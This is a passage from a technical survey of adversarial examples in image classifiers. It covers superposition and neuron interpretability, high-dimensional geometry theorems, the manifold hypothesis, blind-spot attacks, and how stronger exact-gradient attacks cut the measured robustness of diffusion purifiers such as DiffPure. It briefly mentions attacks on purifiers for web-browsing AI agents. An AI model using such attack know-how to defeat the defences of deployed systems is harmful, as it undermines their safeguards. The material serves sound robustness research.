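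Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret before, and 99 to 100% were afterwards. Neurons in smaller versions stood for broader categories, such as cars in general where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds of car. They did not combine unrelated things to save space. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on the chosen thresholds.

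*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for questions about a password-cracking program and for questions about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the apostle. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

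Other work supports the same view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Owen Lewis, who had argued that superposition causes adversarial examples, co-wrote that paper. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

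These findings weaken one argument for the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis had argued that reduced superposition would explain why adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret. If better architecture can make neurons just as easy to interpret without adversarial training, interpretability is a poor sign of robustness.

They do not refute the account, because features can overlap outside the neurons. In a transformer, the neurons in each layer read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers shared by all layers. The vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues have 1,536 neurons in each of 12 layers, but a residual stream of only 384 dimensions. Even if each neuron represented exactly one feature, the 18,432 neurons could not all write in perpendicular directions, so activating one would change what others read.

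Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects transformers that are using most of their capacity to have compression in the residual stream and little in the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that a perfect list of features would not remove interference, because the features would still have to pass through a space with too few dimensions.

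The neuron studies also mostly describe ordinary inputs, and their clearest figures come from strong activations. The kind of attack Gorton and Lewis describe adds up many weak activations in combinations that ordinary inputs never produce. A neuron that appears to detect only one feature in natural photographs could still respond to such a combination.

A network with clean neurons and little overlap elsewhere would count against the account if it were still easy to fool. Cammarata's image models would be a good first test. If the retrained InceptionV1 were as vulnerable as the original, mixed neurons could not have been the main reason for the original's vulnerability.

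## The case that high-dimensional geometry explains more than either

The geometric view is that adversarial examples come more from the number of values in a network's input than from its data or features. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every point in a large region can lie close to the region's edge, whatever the region's shape. If images fill their space in this way, every classifier has a class boundary near almost every image, and neither more data nor better features can move it away.

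### Why almost everything is near an edge

A sphere of radius 1 shows the effect, which mathematicians call concentration of measure. Paint its northern half, then carry the paint past the equator by a distance ε along the surface. If ε is 0.1, the painted share of an ordinary globe rises from 50% to 55%. On a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the painted share is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$$

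With $n = 3{,}072$, as for a CIFAR-10 image, the same strip leaves at most one point in seven million unpainted, and a strip half as wide leaves at most 1.3%. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates add up to 1, and its height above the equator is one of those coordinates, so that height is typically only about 0.018. Nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, as in the bound for the concentric spheres.

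By the isoperimetric inequality, any region that covers at least half of the sphere, once widened by ε, is at least as large as a half-sphere widened by ε. Suppose a classifier labels less than half of the sphere "cat". The other labels cover more than half, and widening their region by 0.1 takes in almost the whole sphere. Almost every point therefore either has a label other than "cat" or lies within 0.1 of a point that does.

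### Theorems about every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this argument from points on a sphere to images, whose values lie between 0 and 1 and so fill a cube. They assume that no class is too tightly packed. If $U_c$ is the highest density that class $c$ reaches anywhere, relative to an even spread over the cube, and the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to $c$, then a random image of that class is either misclassified or within an ℓ2 distance ε of another label with probability at least

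$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The formula uses the corrected exponent from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The number of dimensions does not appear in it, but the cube's diagonal has length $\sqrt n$, so a fixed ε becomes smaller relative to the diagonal as images grow. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74. For an evenly spread class, with $U_c = 1$, fewer than one image in 100,000 would be safe from perturbations of that length. However, the theorem allows the attacker to concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels, which the usual ℓ∞ budget forbids. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the formula gives a probability below zero, so it guarantees nothing.

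Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption about where images come from. They suppose that a generator turns $d$ random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, into an image, as many image-generating networks do. The generator must be smooth, meaning that a change of length $t$ in those numbers moves the image by at most $Lt$. If no class makes up more than half of the images, the share of images with another label within distance η is at least

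$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}$$

At η = 2$L$ this share is 83%. If $L$ is 1 and images are about as long as the vectors that produce them, a typical image has length $\sqrt d$. A perturbation of length 2 is a fifth of that length when $d$ is 100, and a fiftieth when $d$ is 10,000. A companion theorem offers another explanation for transfer. If two accurate classifiers rarely disagree, a single small perturbation changes both their answers on most images.

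### How people and photographs escape the theorems

Both theorems concern changes of label, which aren't always mistakes, because a perfect classifier has to change its answer where the true class changes. The theorems also cover every classifier, including a person. If they applied to real photographs with a small ε, most pictures of cats would be a tiny change away from pictures that people call something else. People make some errors on attacked images, but imperceptible changes rarely make them see a cat as a dog. Fawzi and colleagues accept that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

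Measurements of photographs support the same conclusion. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the directions in which they vary most, and found that the box's volume shrank roughly as $e^{-\lambda n}$ or faster. For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96. The peak density $U_c$ must then be at least $e^{\lambda n}$, which far outweighs the other term in the theorem. At 32 by 32 pixels, where λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance of 22.6 between two images of random noise. The volumes are rough, because there were too few photographs and the researchers had to add dozens of altered copies of each, but they would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to guarantee anything at small ε.

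Shafahi and colleagues anticipated this objection. They noted that adding a little random noise gives even perfectly thin data some volume, so the bound applies to the noisy images. This makes $U_c$ finite, though it can still be extremely large. Tight packing doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists either, because the classes must also lie far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check this for real photographs.

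Even where the theorems apply, they explain only part of the weakness. Fawzi and colleagues fitted a generator with $d = 100$ to CIFAR-10 and calculated that, for any classifier, a perturbation of 10% of an image's length is enough to change the label of at least a quarter of the images. For an ordinary network 0.02% was enough, and for an adversarially trained one 0.2%. The bound therefore allows robustness 500 and 50 times greater than these networks achieved, although Fawzi and colleagues suspect that it overstates how robust a classifier can be. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which reports the concentric-spheres experiment, Gilmer and colleagues add that an impossibility result based on a classifier's error rate would still allow a defence, provided it generalised better.

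### Does a larger image make a network easier to fool?

Another group of theorems makes no assumption about how images are spread, because they concern networks with random weights. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They proved that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the network's yes-or-no answer. For a typical input $x$ with $d$ values, the step has length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which is essentially as short as possible. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, that is a constant times about 1/388 of the image's length.

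The proof uses three facts about such a network: its output is small, its gradient is not small, and its gradient hardly changes nearby. Moving a short distance against the gradient is therefore enough to push the output past zero. The theorem requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen much, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU networks of any width, but the perturbation is longer and the paper gives no method for finding it.

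A random network has no training data to generalise from and no learned features, so neither of the main accounts explains its fragility. However, it also hasn't learned any correct answers that a perturbation could change, and training alters its weights. The theorems show that this kind of network is fragile before training, but they don't explain why training fails to remove that fragility.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues took photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images labelled with the generator that made them, and shrank each set to four sizes. They then trained 192 networks, covering four designs, each with either no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression or denoising. The table shows how much an attacker had to change a typical colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

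| Image set | 64 × 64 pixels | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| AI image generators | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Larger images were consistently easier to attack. If a perturbation of fixed total length were enough at every size, as in the cube theorem, the change per value would have fallen by a factor of 6.25 from the smallest images to the largest. It fell by factors of 2.4 to 4.8.

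But the number of pixels can't be the whole cause. A network given images 256 pixels wide could average each 4-by-4 block and then do whatever the 64-pixel network does. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this network would be at least as hard to fool, though it might lose some accuracy by discarding fine detail. Shafahi and colleagues proved, similarly, that enlarging handwritten digits by copying each pixel into a block leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the length of the image vector. Ordinary networks trained on the enlarged digits were still much easier to fool, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They also found a CIFAR-10 network far more fragile than a digit network with almost the same number of inputs (3,072 compared with 3,136). So robustness also depends on the variety of the images and on how networks use fine detail,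 which are properties of the data and the learned features.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Dimension may also matter through the size of the network. Fitting $n$ training examples generally takes about $n$ adjustable parameters, just as solving $n$ equations takes $n$ unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the dimension of the input. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that means roughly 154 million parameters instead of 50,000, if $d$ is the number of colour values. With $p$ parameters, and leaving out logarithms and a factor for label noise, the law of robustness is

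$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The Lipschitz constant, $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$, is the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as its input changes. A large value allows small perturbations to have large effects.

The proof uses concentration of measure again. On a high-dimensional sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't be near +1 on a fair share of points and near −1 on another fair share. The chance that it matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of networks with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. The theorem assumes some noise in the labels, a network that fits part of that noise, and inputs that concentrate as they do on a sphere or are a mixture of groups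 that do.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising until the networks had 3 million. If the digits' effective dimension is 15 to 150, the law predicts that robustness requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it predicts 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They call this comparison "highly speculative" because it depends on a guess about effective dimension and equates a smooth fit to the training data with robustness on new images.

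On this view, a network can be fragile because it is too small. More data would then make a network of fixed size more fragile if it still fits the noise, because the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit, about $nd$, grows with $n$. But size alone is not enough. The network of Schmidt and colleagues was large enough to be robust on its training images, yet it was much less robust on new ones. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites models that stay fragile however many parameters they have. Peter also shows that the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit depends on the data. If the inputs concentrate less tightly than on a sphere, the law still holds as long as there are not too many parameters relative to examples, but for some such data a smooth fit needs only about $n\sqrt d$ parameters.

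Bubeck and Sellke left the link between smooth fitting and robust generalisation as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues took a first step towards solving it in *Does Order Matter* (2026). They proved that a sufficiently smooth function that fits label noise must do worse under attack on new data than on its training data, because noise can't be predicted and smoothness keeps the training loss low even under attack. They also studied how large the Lipschitz constant must be. Over all bounded smooth functions, it must be of order $n^{1/d}$, as in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which drops the assumption about concentration. Among functions with low loss under attack, it also depends on the size of the perturbation. These results are purely theoretical, use squared error instead of a classification loss, and don't involve the number of parameters. They also have little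 bearing on images, because with a million examples and 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.0045.

### The region a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues applied the geometric argument to the network's own view of a class. They define the class's perceptual manifold as every possible image that the network assigns to it with high confidence:

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in the image and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. To sample this region, they start from an image of uniform random noise and change it by gradient ascent to increase the probability of a class such as "cat". They clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times, each time from new noise.

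They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio is

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along their $j$th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high. The table shows approximate results for CIFAR-10.

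| | Natural images of a class | Ordinary network | Most robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 10 | 3,060 | 250 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 20 | at least 500 | at least 150 |

The ordinary network's "cat" region thus spreads over nearly all of the 3,072 directions, and images sampled from it look like noise. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP, a network that matches images to text, had similar figures, and the region for a string of gibberish was as large as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

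Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this extensive must pass close to every image. To make the argument precise, they model it as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random point is then

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2$$

$R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. Each coordinate of the gap between two random points has variance 1/6. In the $D-d$ directions that the ellipsoid does not span, the full gap remains, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, the gap has length about $\sqrt{d/6}$, and the ellipsoid's radius covers some or all of it. In their simulations, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. The usual attack budget allows a squared length of only 3, so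 the model explains the trend better than it explains imperceptible attacks.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions that lay farther from random noise. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. Distances from real photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for "horse", "dog" and "deer" had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and some of their samples were recognisable animals. The ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

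### What the dimension measures

The estimates depend heavily on how Salvatore and colleagues drew the samples. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so the starting points already have a participation ratio of about 3,072. If a network reaches 90% confidence in "cat" after a tiny change, the samples are still almost uniform noise and the ratio hardly falls, so it mainly reflects how short the path was. The link between dimension and distance is therefore partly an artefact of the procedure that produces both.

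Strictly speaking, the region has the same dimension in every network. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so a small neighbourhood around any image inside the region, extending in all 3,072 directions, also lies inside it. The estimates describe how evenly the samples spread, and the ellipsoid formula shows why width matters too. If $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is zero, the two terms add up to $D/6$ for any $d$, so extra dimensions do not bring the region closer.

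The confidence threshold also complicates the comparison. Robust networks typically assign a correctly classified test image a probability of only 60 to 70%, so their 90% region excludes most real photographs and takes a larger perturbation to reach. Rescaling a network's output scores would also change this region without changing the network's robust accuracy. A fairer comparison would first match the networks' confidence.

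The relation across the 18 networks is also only a correlation. Adversarial training could make networks robust and, as a side effect, narrow their class regions. The match is loose in places. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", and its samples still looked like noise. Nobody had trained any of these networks to narrow its regions directly. If someone narrowed a network's regions without adversarial training and it became robust, the causal claim would be much stronger.

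Even then, the result could be read as support for either main account. A defender of the generalisation account would say that the network extended its "cat" label into empty space because its training data included no noise images labelled as not cats. Adding suitable data there should shrink the "cat" region. Salvatore and colleagues note that training on images from a generative model, a successful defence, fits their explanation.

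A wide region fits the representation account just as well, especially the version in which features are missing. If a network gives the same confident answer to a cat and to noise, it has no working feature that separates them, which is the excessive invariance of Jacobsen and colleagues on a much larger scale. Salvatore and colleagues argue against the fragile-features version because robust networks shrink the whole region, which is more than they would expect if the networks merely ignored certain features. That argument is not decisive, because a network that stops accepting faint patterns as evidence for "cat" would also reject most of the noise images it had accepted because of those patterns.

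## Whether adversarial examples lie outside the data

Natural photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so almost every possible image looks like static. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, cite estimates that images vary in about 30 dimensions in CIFAR-100 and 45 in ImageNet. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. Many researchers have explained adversarial examples by saying that an attack pushes an image off this surface, into a region where the network had no training data and its answers are more or less arbitrary.

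If adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, adversarial vulnerability is a failure of extrapolation, which is a form of poor generalisation. Moving each input back to the manifold before classifying it should then correct the problem without changing the classifier.

### How far attacks move an image from the manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of real photographs, so Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a dataset with a known one, called FONTS. Each image shows a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 typefaces, and a program uses six numbers to shift, shear, scale and rotate the letter. The images of a given letter and typeface therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 pixel values. For EMNIST (an extension of MNIST), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces), the researchers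 approximated the manifold by training an image generator for each class.

They attacked ordinary networks with a version of PGD that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how far an attacked FONTS image was from the manifold, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the values of the six numbers that gave the closest image. For EMNIST, they measured the distance to a flat surface through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

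Their first finding was that ordinary attacks leave the manifold. For almost all of the 4,377 attacked FONTS images, the closest point on the manifold was the original image, so the attacks had moved the images away from the manifold at nearly a right angle. The 3,837 attacked EMNIST images gave the same result.

In the *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, they explain why this should happen. Suppose training has brought the loss $g$ close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an image $x$. A small step $v$ along the manifold then leaves the loss unchanged, so

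$$\nabla g(x)^\top v = 0$$

The gradient has no component along the surface, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves directly off the surface. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports a similar pattern in CLIP, where attacks shift the network's internal representation of an image towards directions that clean images rarely use.

But moving an image off the manifold is not enough to fool a network. A random direction in 784 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface, with a perpendicular component about 99.6% of its full length. Random noise therefore moves an image about as far off the manifold as an attack of the same length, yet the noise usually doesn't fool the network. The hypothesis does not yet explain why a few directions are so much more likely to cause errors than the rest.

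*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* suggests that adversarial examples arise because a class boundary can separate the training images well and still tilt close to them in directions where images hardly vary, since training does little to correct the tilt. Goh found that linear features are fragile in exactly those directions, so the manifold explanation and the fragile-features explanation may partly describe the same weakness. The two conflict only if the manifold has no thickness. In the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a network learned to recognise real frogs from perturbations alone, which would have been impossible if real images never varied in the directions of those perturbations.

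### Errors that stay on the manifold

Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, which was the second finding of Stutz and colleagues. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the numbers $z$ from which a generator produces the image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the generator, $f$ the classifier and $\zeta$ the change, which is limited by $\eta = 0.3$. Each generator produces only one class, so the correct answer should stay the same. The changes make visual sense, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and on CelebA the generators were too poor to make many realistic ones. Salvatore and colleagues cite this finding as proof that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

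Stutz and colleagues trained the same network design on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks for each amount. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The relation between the two was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and looser on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator was less accurate. They concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors. Training on these examples also improved accuracy on clean images, especially when the training set was small.

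Ordinary attacks, by contrast, succeeded about as often against normally trained networks with low test error as against those with high test error. Simple fully connected networks failed under almost 100% of attacks whatever their test error. A success rate that high could hide a real improvement, but on CelebA the researchers also measured the average size of the perturbation needed and reached the same conclusion. Adversarially trained networks did become more robust as their test error fell, but on FONTS they needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the clean accuracy of ordinary training.

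These results limit what the spheres experiment by Gilmer and colleagues can show about photographs, because the errors that more data removed in that experiment were all on-manifold. Ordinary attacks on images mostly exploit directions that clean images don't cover, and more clean images of the same kind add little information about those directions. If the fault is a lack of coverage, the missing data are off-manifold images, which adversarial training supplies.

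### Blind spots in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training covers the surroundings of the training images, but a new image may lie far from all of them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested whether robustness fades with this distance. They measured it inside a network, because distances between raw pixels say little about whether two pictures are alike:

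$$D(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big\|h(x)-h(x_i)\big\|_2$$

One study measured how far each test image was from the training data using its five closest training images, comparing images by their activations in a late layer of a network. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacks on correctly classified test images succeeded more often when the images were farther from the training data. The trend was similar whether the activations came from an ordinary or an adversarially trained network, and for CIFAR-10 it held with up to 1,000 neighbours instead of five. This is only a correlation, since unusual images may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

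They then made new test images by changing the contrast and brightness of MNIST digits. People can still read these digits, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues could also classify them. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. A fixed perturbation budget has more effect at lower contrast, so the last column reduces the budget in proportion to the contrast.

| Value of black | Value of white | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, reduced budget |
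|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98.2% | 9.7% | – |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 1 | 98.5% | 93.65% | 82.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 98.4% | 98.6% | 82.45% |
| 0.30 | 1 | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

For the smallest change in contrast, most of the increase in attack success disappeared once the budget was reduced. A dark grey background was much more damaging. Almost every attack succeeded, although clean accuracy was unaffected. On Fashion-MNIST, a milder change raised the success rate from 6.4% to 55.95% with the reduced budget. Two defences with mathematical guarantees had similar blind spots. Zhang and colleagues say this is because training can optimise those guarantees only on the training images.

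The network remained accurate on the grey digits, which are still valid data, but lost its robustness. This supports the generalisation account, at least for adversarially trained networks. Distance from the training data doesn't fully explain the loss, because in the two cases that Zhang and colleagues checked, changing the contrast made attacks far more successful but barely altered the distances $D$. A more specific explanation is that the MNIST network relied on pushing pixels towards black or white, as its poor accuracy in random noise had suggested. This works only if the background starts close to black. If so, the network had learned a feature that was robust for its training images but fragile for slightly different ones.

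### How DiffPure moves images back

Purification applies the proposed cure. A generative model that has learned what natural images look like alters the input before an ordinary classifier labels it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, DiffPure. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can generate new ones by starting from pure noise.

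DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image $x_a$:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets the amount. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^*=0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, this keeps about 95% of the image's contrast and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8, so the noise largely masks the change.

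The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, running time backwards from $t^*$ to 0:

$$d\hat x=-\tfrac12\,\beta(t)\big[\hat x+2s_\theta(\hat x,t)\big]dt+\sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the learned score, which points towards images that are more probable at that level of noise, and $\beta(t)$ is the rate at which the forward process adds noise. The last term adds a little fresh noise at each step, so two purifications of the same image give different results. The classifier then labels the purified image. Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs to train on attacked images.

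Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. Noise also brings the distributions of cat and dog pictures closer together, so too much of it destroys the evidence for the correct label. They also proved an upper limit on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The limit starts at the size of the perturbation and grows with $t^*$, so it doesn't guarantee that purification removes the perturbation. In their experiments, robust accuracy rose and then fell as they increased the noise, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

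DiffPure's first scores were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was between 40.93% and 44.39% for three classifiers. One of the researchers' own tests already suggested a problem, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 39.86% when they removed the noise by a deterministic method, although clean accuracy rose slightly.

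### Lower scores under stronger attacks

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient through all its denoising steps, and storing every step takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues avoided this by solving a second equation to recover the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors made this method unreliable. They instead computed gradients through a purifier with fewer denoising steps and averaged them over 20 random draws. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% when the same kind of attack used the original gradient method. Another diffusion-based purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. *ADBM* (2024) used a different attack and reports a similar figure of 45.83% for DiffPure.

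The most thorough recent evaluation is *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024, last revised February 2026). They corrected errors in earlier programs for computing the exact gradient. They also objected to testing each attacked image with a single purification. The purifier is random, so the classifier may get an image right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and someone sending spam or phishing messages can try again. They therefore purified each image ten times and scored the defence in two ways. The stricter score counts an image as correct only if the classifier is right all ten times, and the other uses a majority vote.

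The table compares the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The first five rows use the usual budget of 8/255. The evaluations used different classifiers and samples of a few hundred images, so small differences mean little.

| Evaluation | Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD through a shortened purifier | One purification | 46.84% |
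| Yuezhang and Wei | PGD, same random draws in attack and test | One purification | 23.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients | Correct all ten times | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Smooth changes, no pixel budget | Majority of 128 | 2.73–3.13% |

Of the clean images, 89.06% passed the strict rule, so the rule is not unfair in itself. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was between 12.11% and 21.09% under the strict rule and around 30% under majority vote. The attack in the last row spreads its changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels and is limited by a measure of perceived similarity, so it tests a different kind of robustness from the other rows. It reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% robust accuracy. *TARO* (2026) describes a newer purifier that is much more robust to this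 attack, but so far the evidence comes from the purifier's own designers.

Other re-evaluations had similar results. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports that an older purifier's robust accuracy fell from 54.90% to 6.08% when attacked with exact gradients. In a small test on 64 correctly classified images, *Keep It Real* (2025) found 14.1% worst-case accuracy for a diffusion purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers purifiers for AI agents that look at web pages. In a test on only 20 pages, accuracy fell from 45% to 30% with one purifier and from 25% to 10% with another when the attacker knew the defence.

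### Why purification partly works

Yuezhang and Wei found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them further from the clean originals, which suggests that purification does not work by restoring those originals. The average ℓ2 distance from the clean image rose from 1.08 after the attack to 3.64 after purification. Most of that movement came from randomness in the purifier.

When the attack and the test used the same random draws, to isolate the effect of randomness, DiffPure's robust accuracy under PGD fell from 71.9% to 23.7%. The lower figure measures how much protection remains when the attacker doesn't have to guess the draws. It doesn't predict what a real attacker would achieve, because a real attacker usually can't know the draws in advance. Averaging gradients over many draws doesn't fully make up for this, because the perturbation that works best on average differs from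 the one that works best against the particular draw in the test.

The remaining protection comes from compression. With the draws fixed, the purifier moved a cluster of slightly different images and shrank its radius from 1.00 to 0.24, so a perturbation also shrank to about a quarter of its size. Robust accuracy rose with compression, from 0.1% when perturbations shrank to 55% of their size to 35.3% when they shrank to 20%. From the amount of compression and the size of perturbation that fools the unprotected classifier, Yuezhang and Wei predicted a robust accuracy of 26.0%, fairly close to the actual 23.7%.

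A simplified model shows which perturbations shrink. If the data follow a Gaussian distribution, one denoising step of size $h$ multiplies a perturbation along a direction with variance $\sigma^2$ by

$$1-\frac{h}{\sigma^2}$$

With $h=0.01$, ten steps leave about 90% of a perturbation along a direction with variance 1, but only 0.1% along one with variance 0.02, so the purifier preserves changes along the manifold and removes those that point away from it. Measurements on a real diffusion model showed broadly the same pattern.

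Purifiers weaken ordinary attacks by shrinking the off-manifold part of the perturbation, which is reasonable evidence that these attacks rely heavily on off-manifold directions. But a purifier would also suppress fragile features, so the result doesn't show that the classifier fails off the manifold for lack of data. Purification also leaves the classifier itself no more robust, since the classifier receives a smaller perturbation and still fails when that perturbation is large enough.

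The lower scores don't refute the manifold explanation either, because the purifier is a learned network too. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with exact gradients works through the whole purification process and can steer the score network towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The network's weights stay the same, but the attacker controls its input and so influences every later step. Their proof doesn't establish whether those images are unnatural ones that a better purifier would have avoided, or natural ones, which would be on-manifold adversarial examples.

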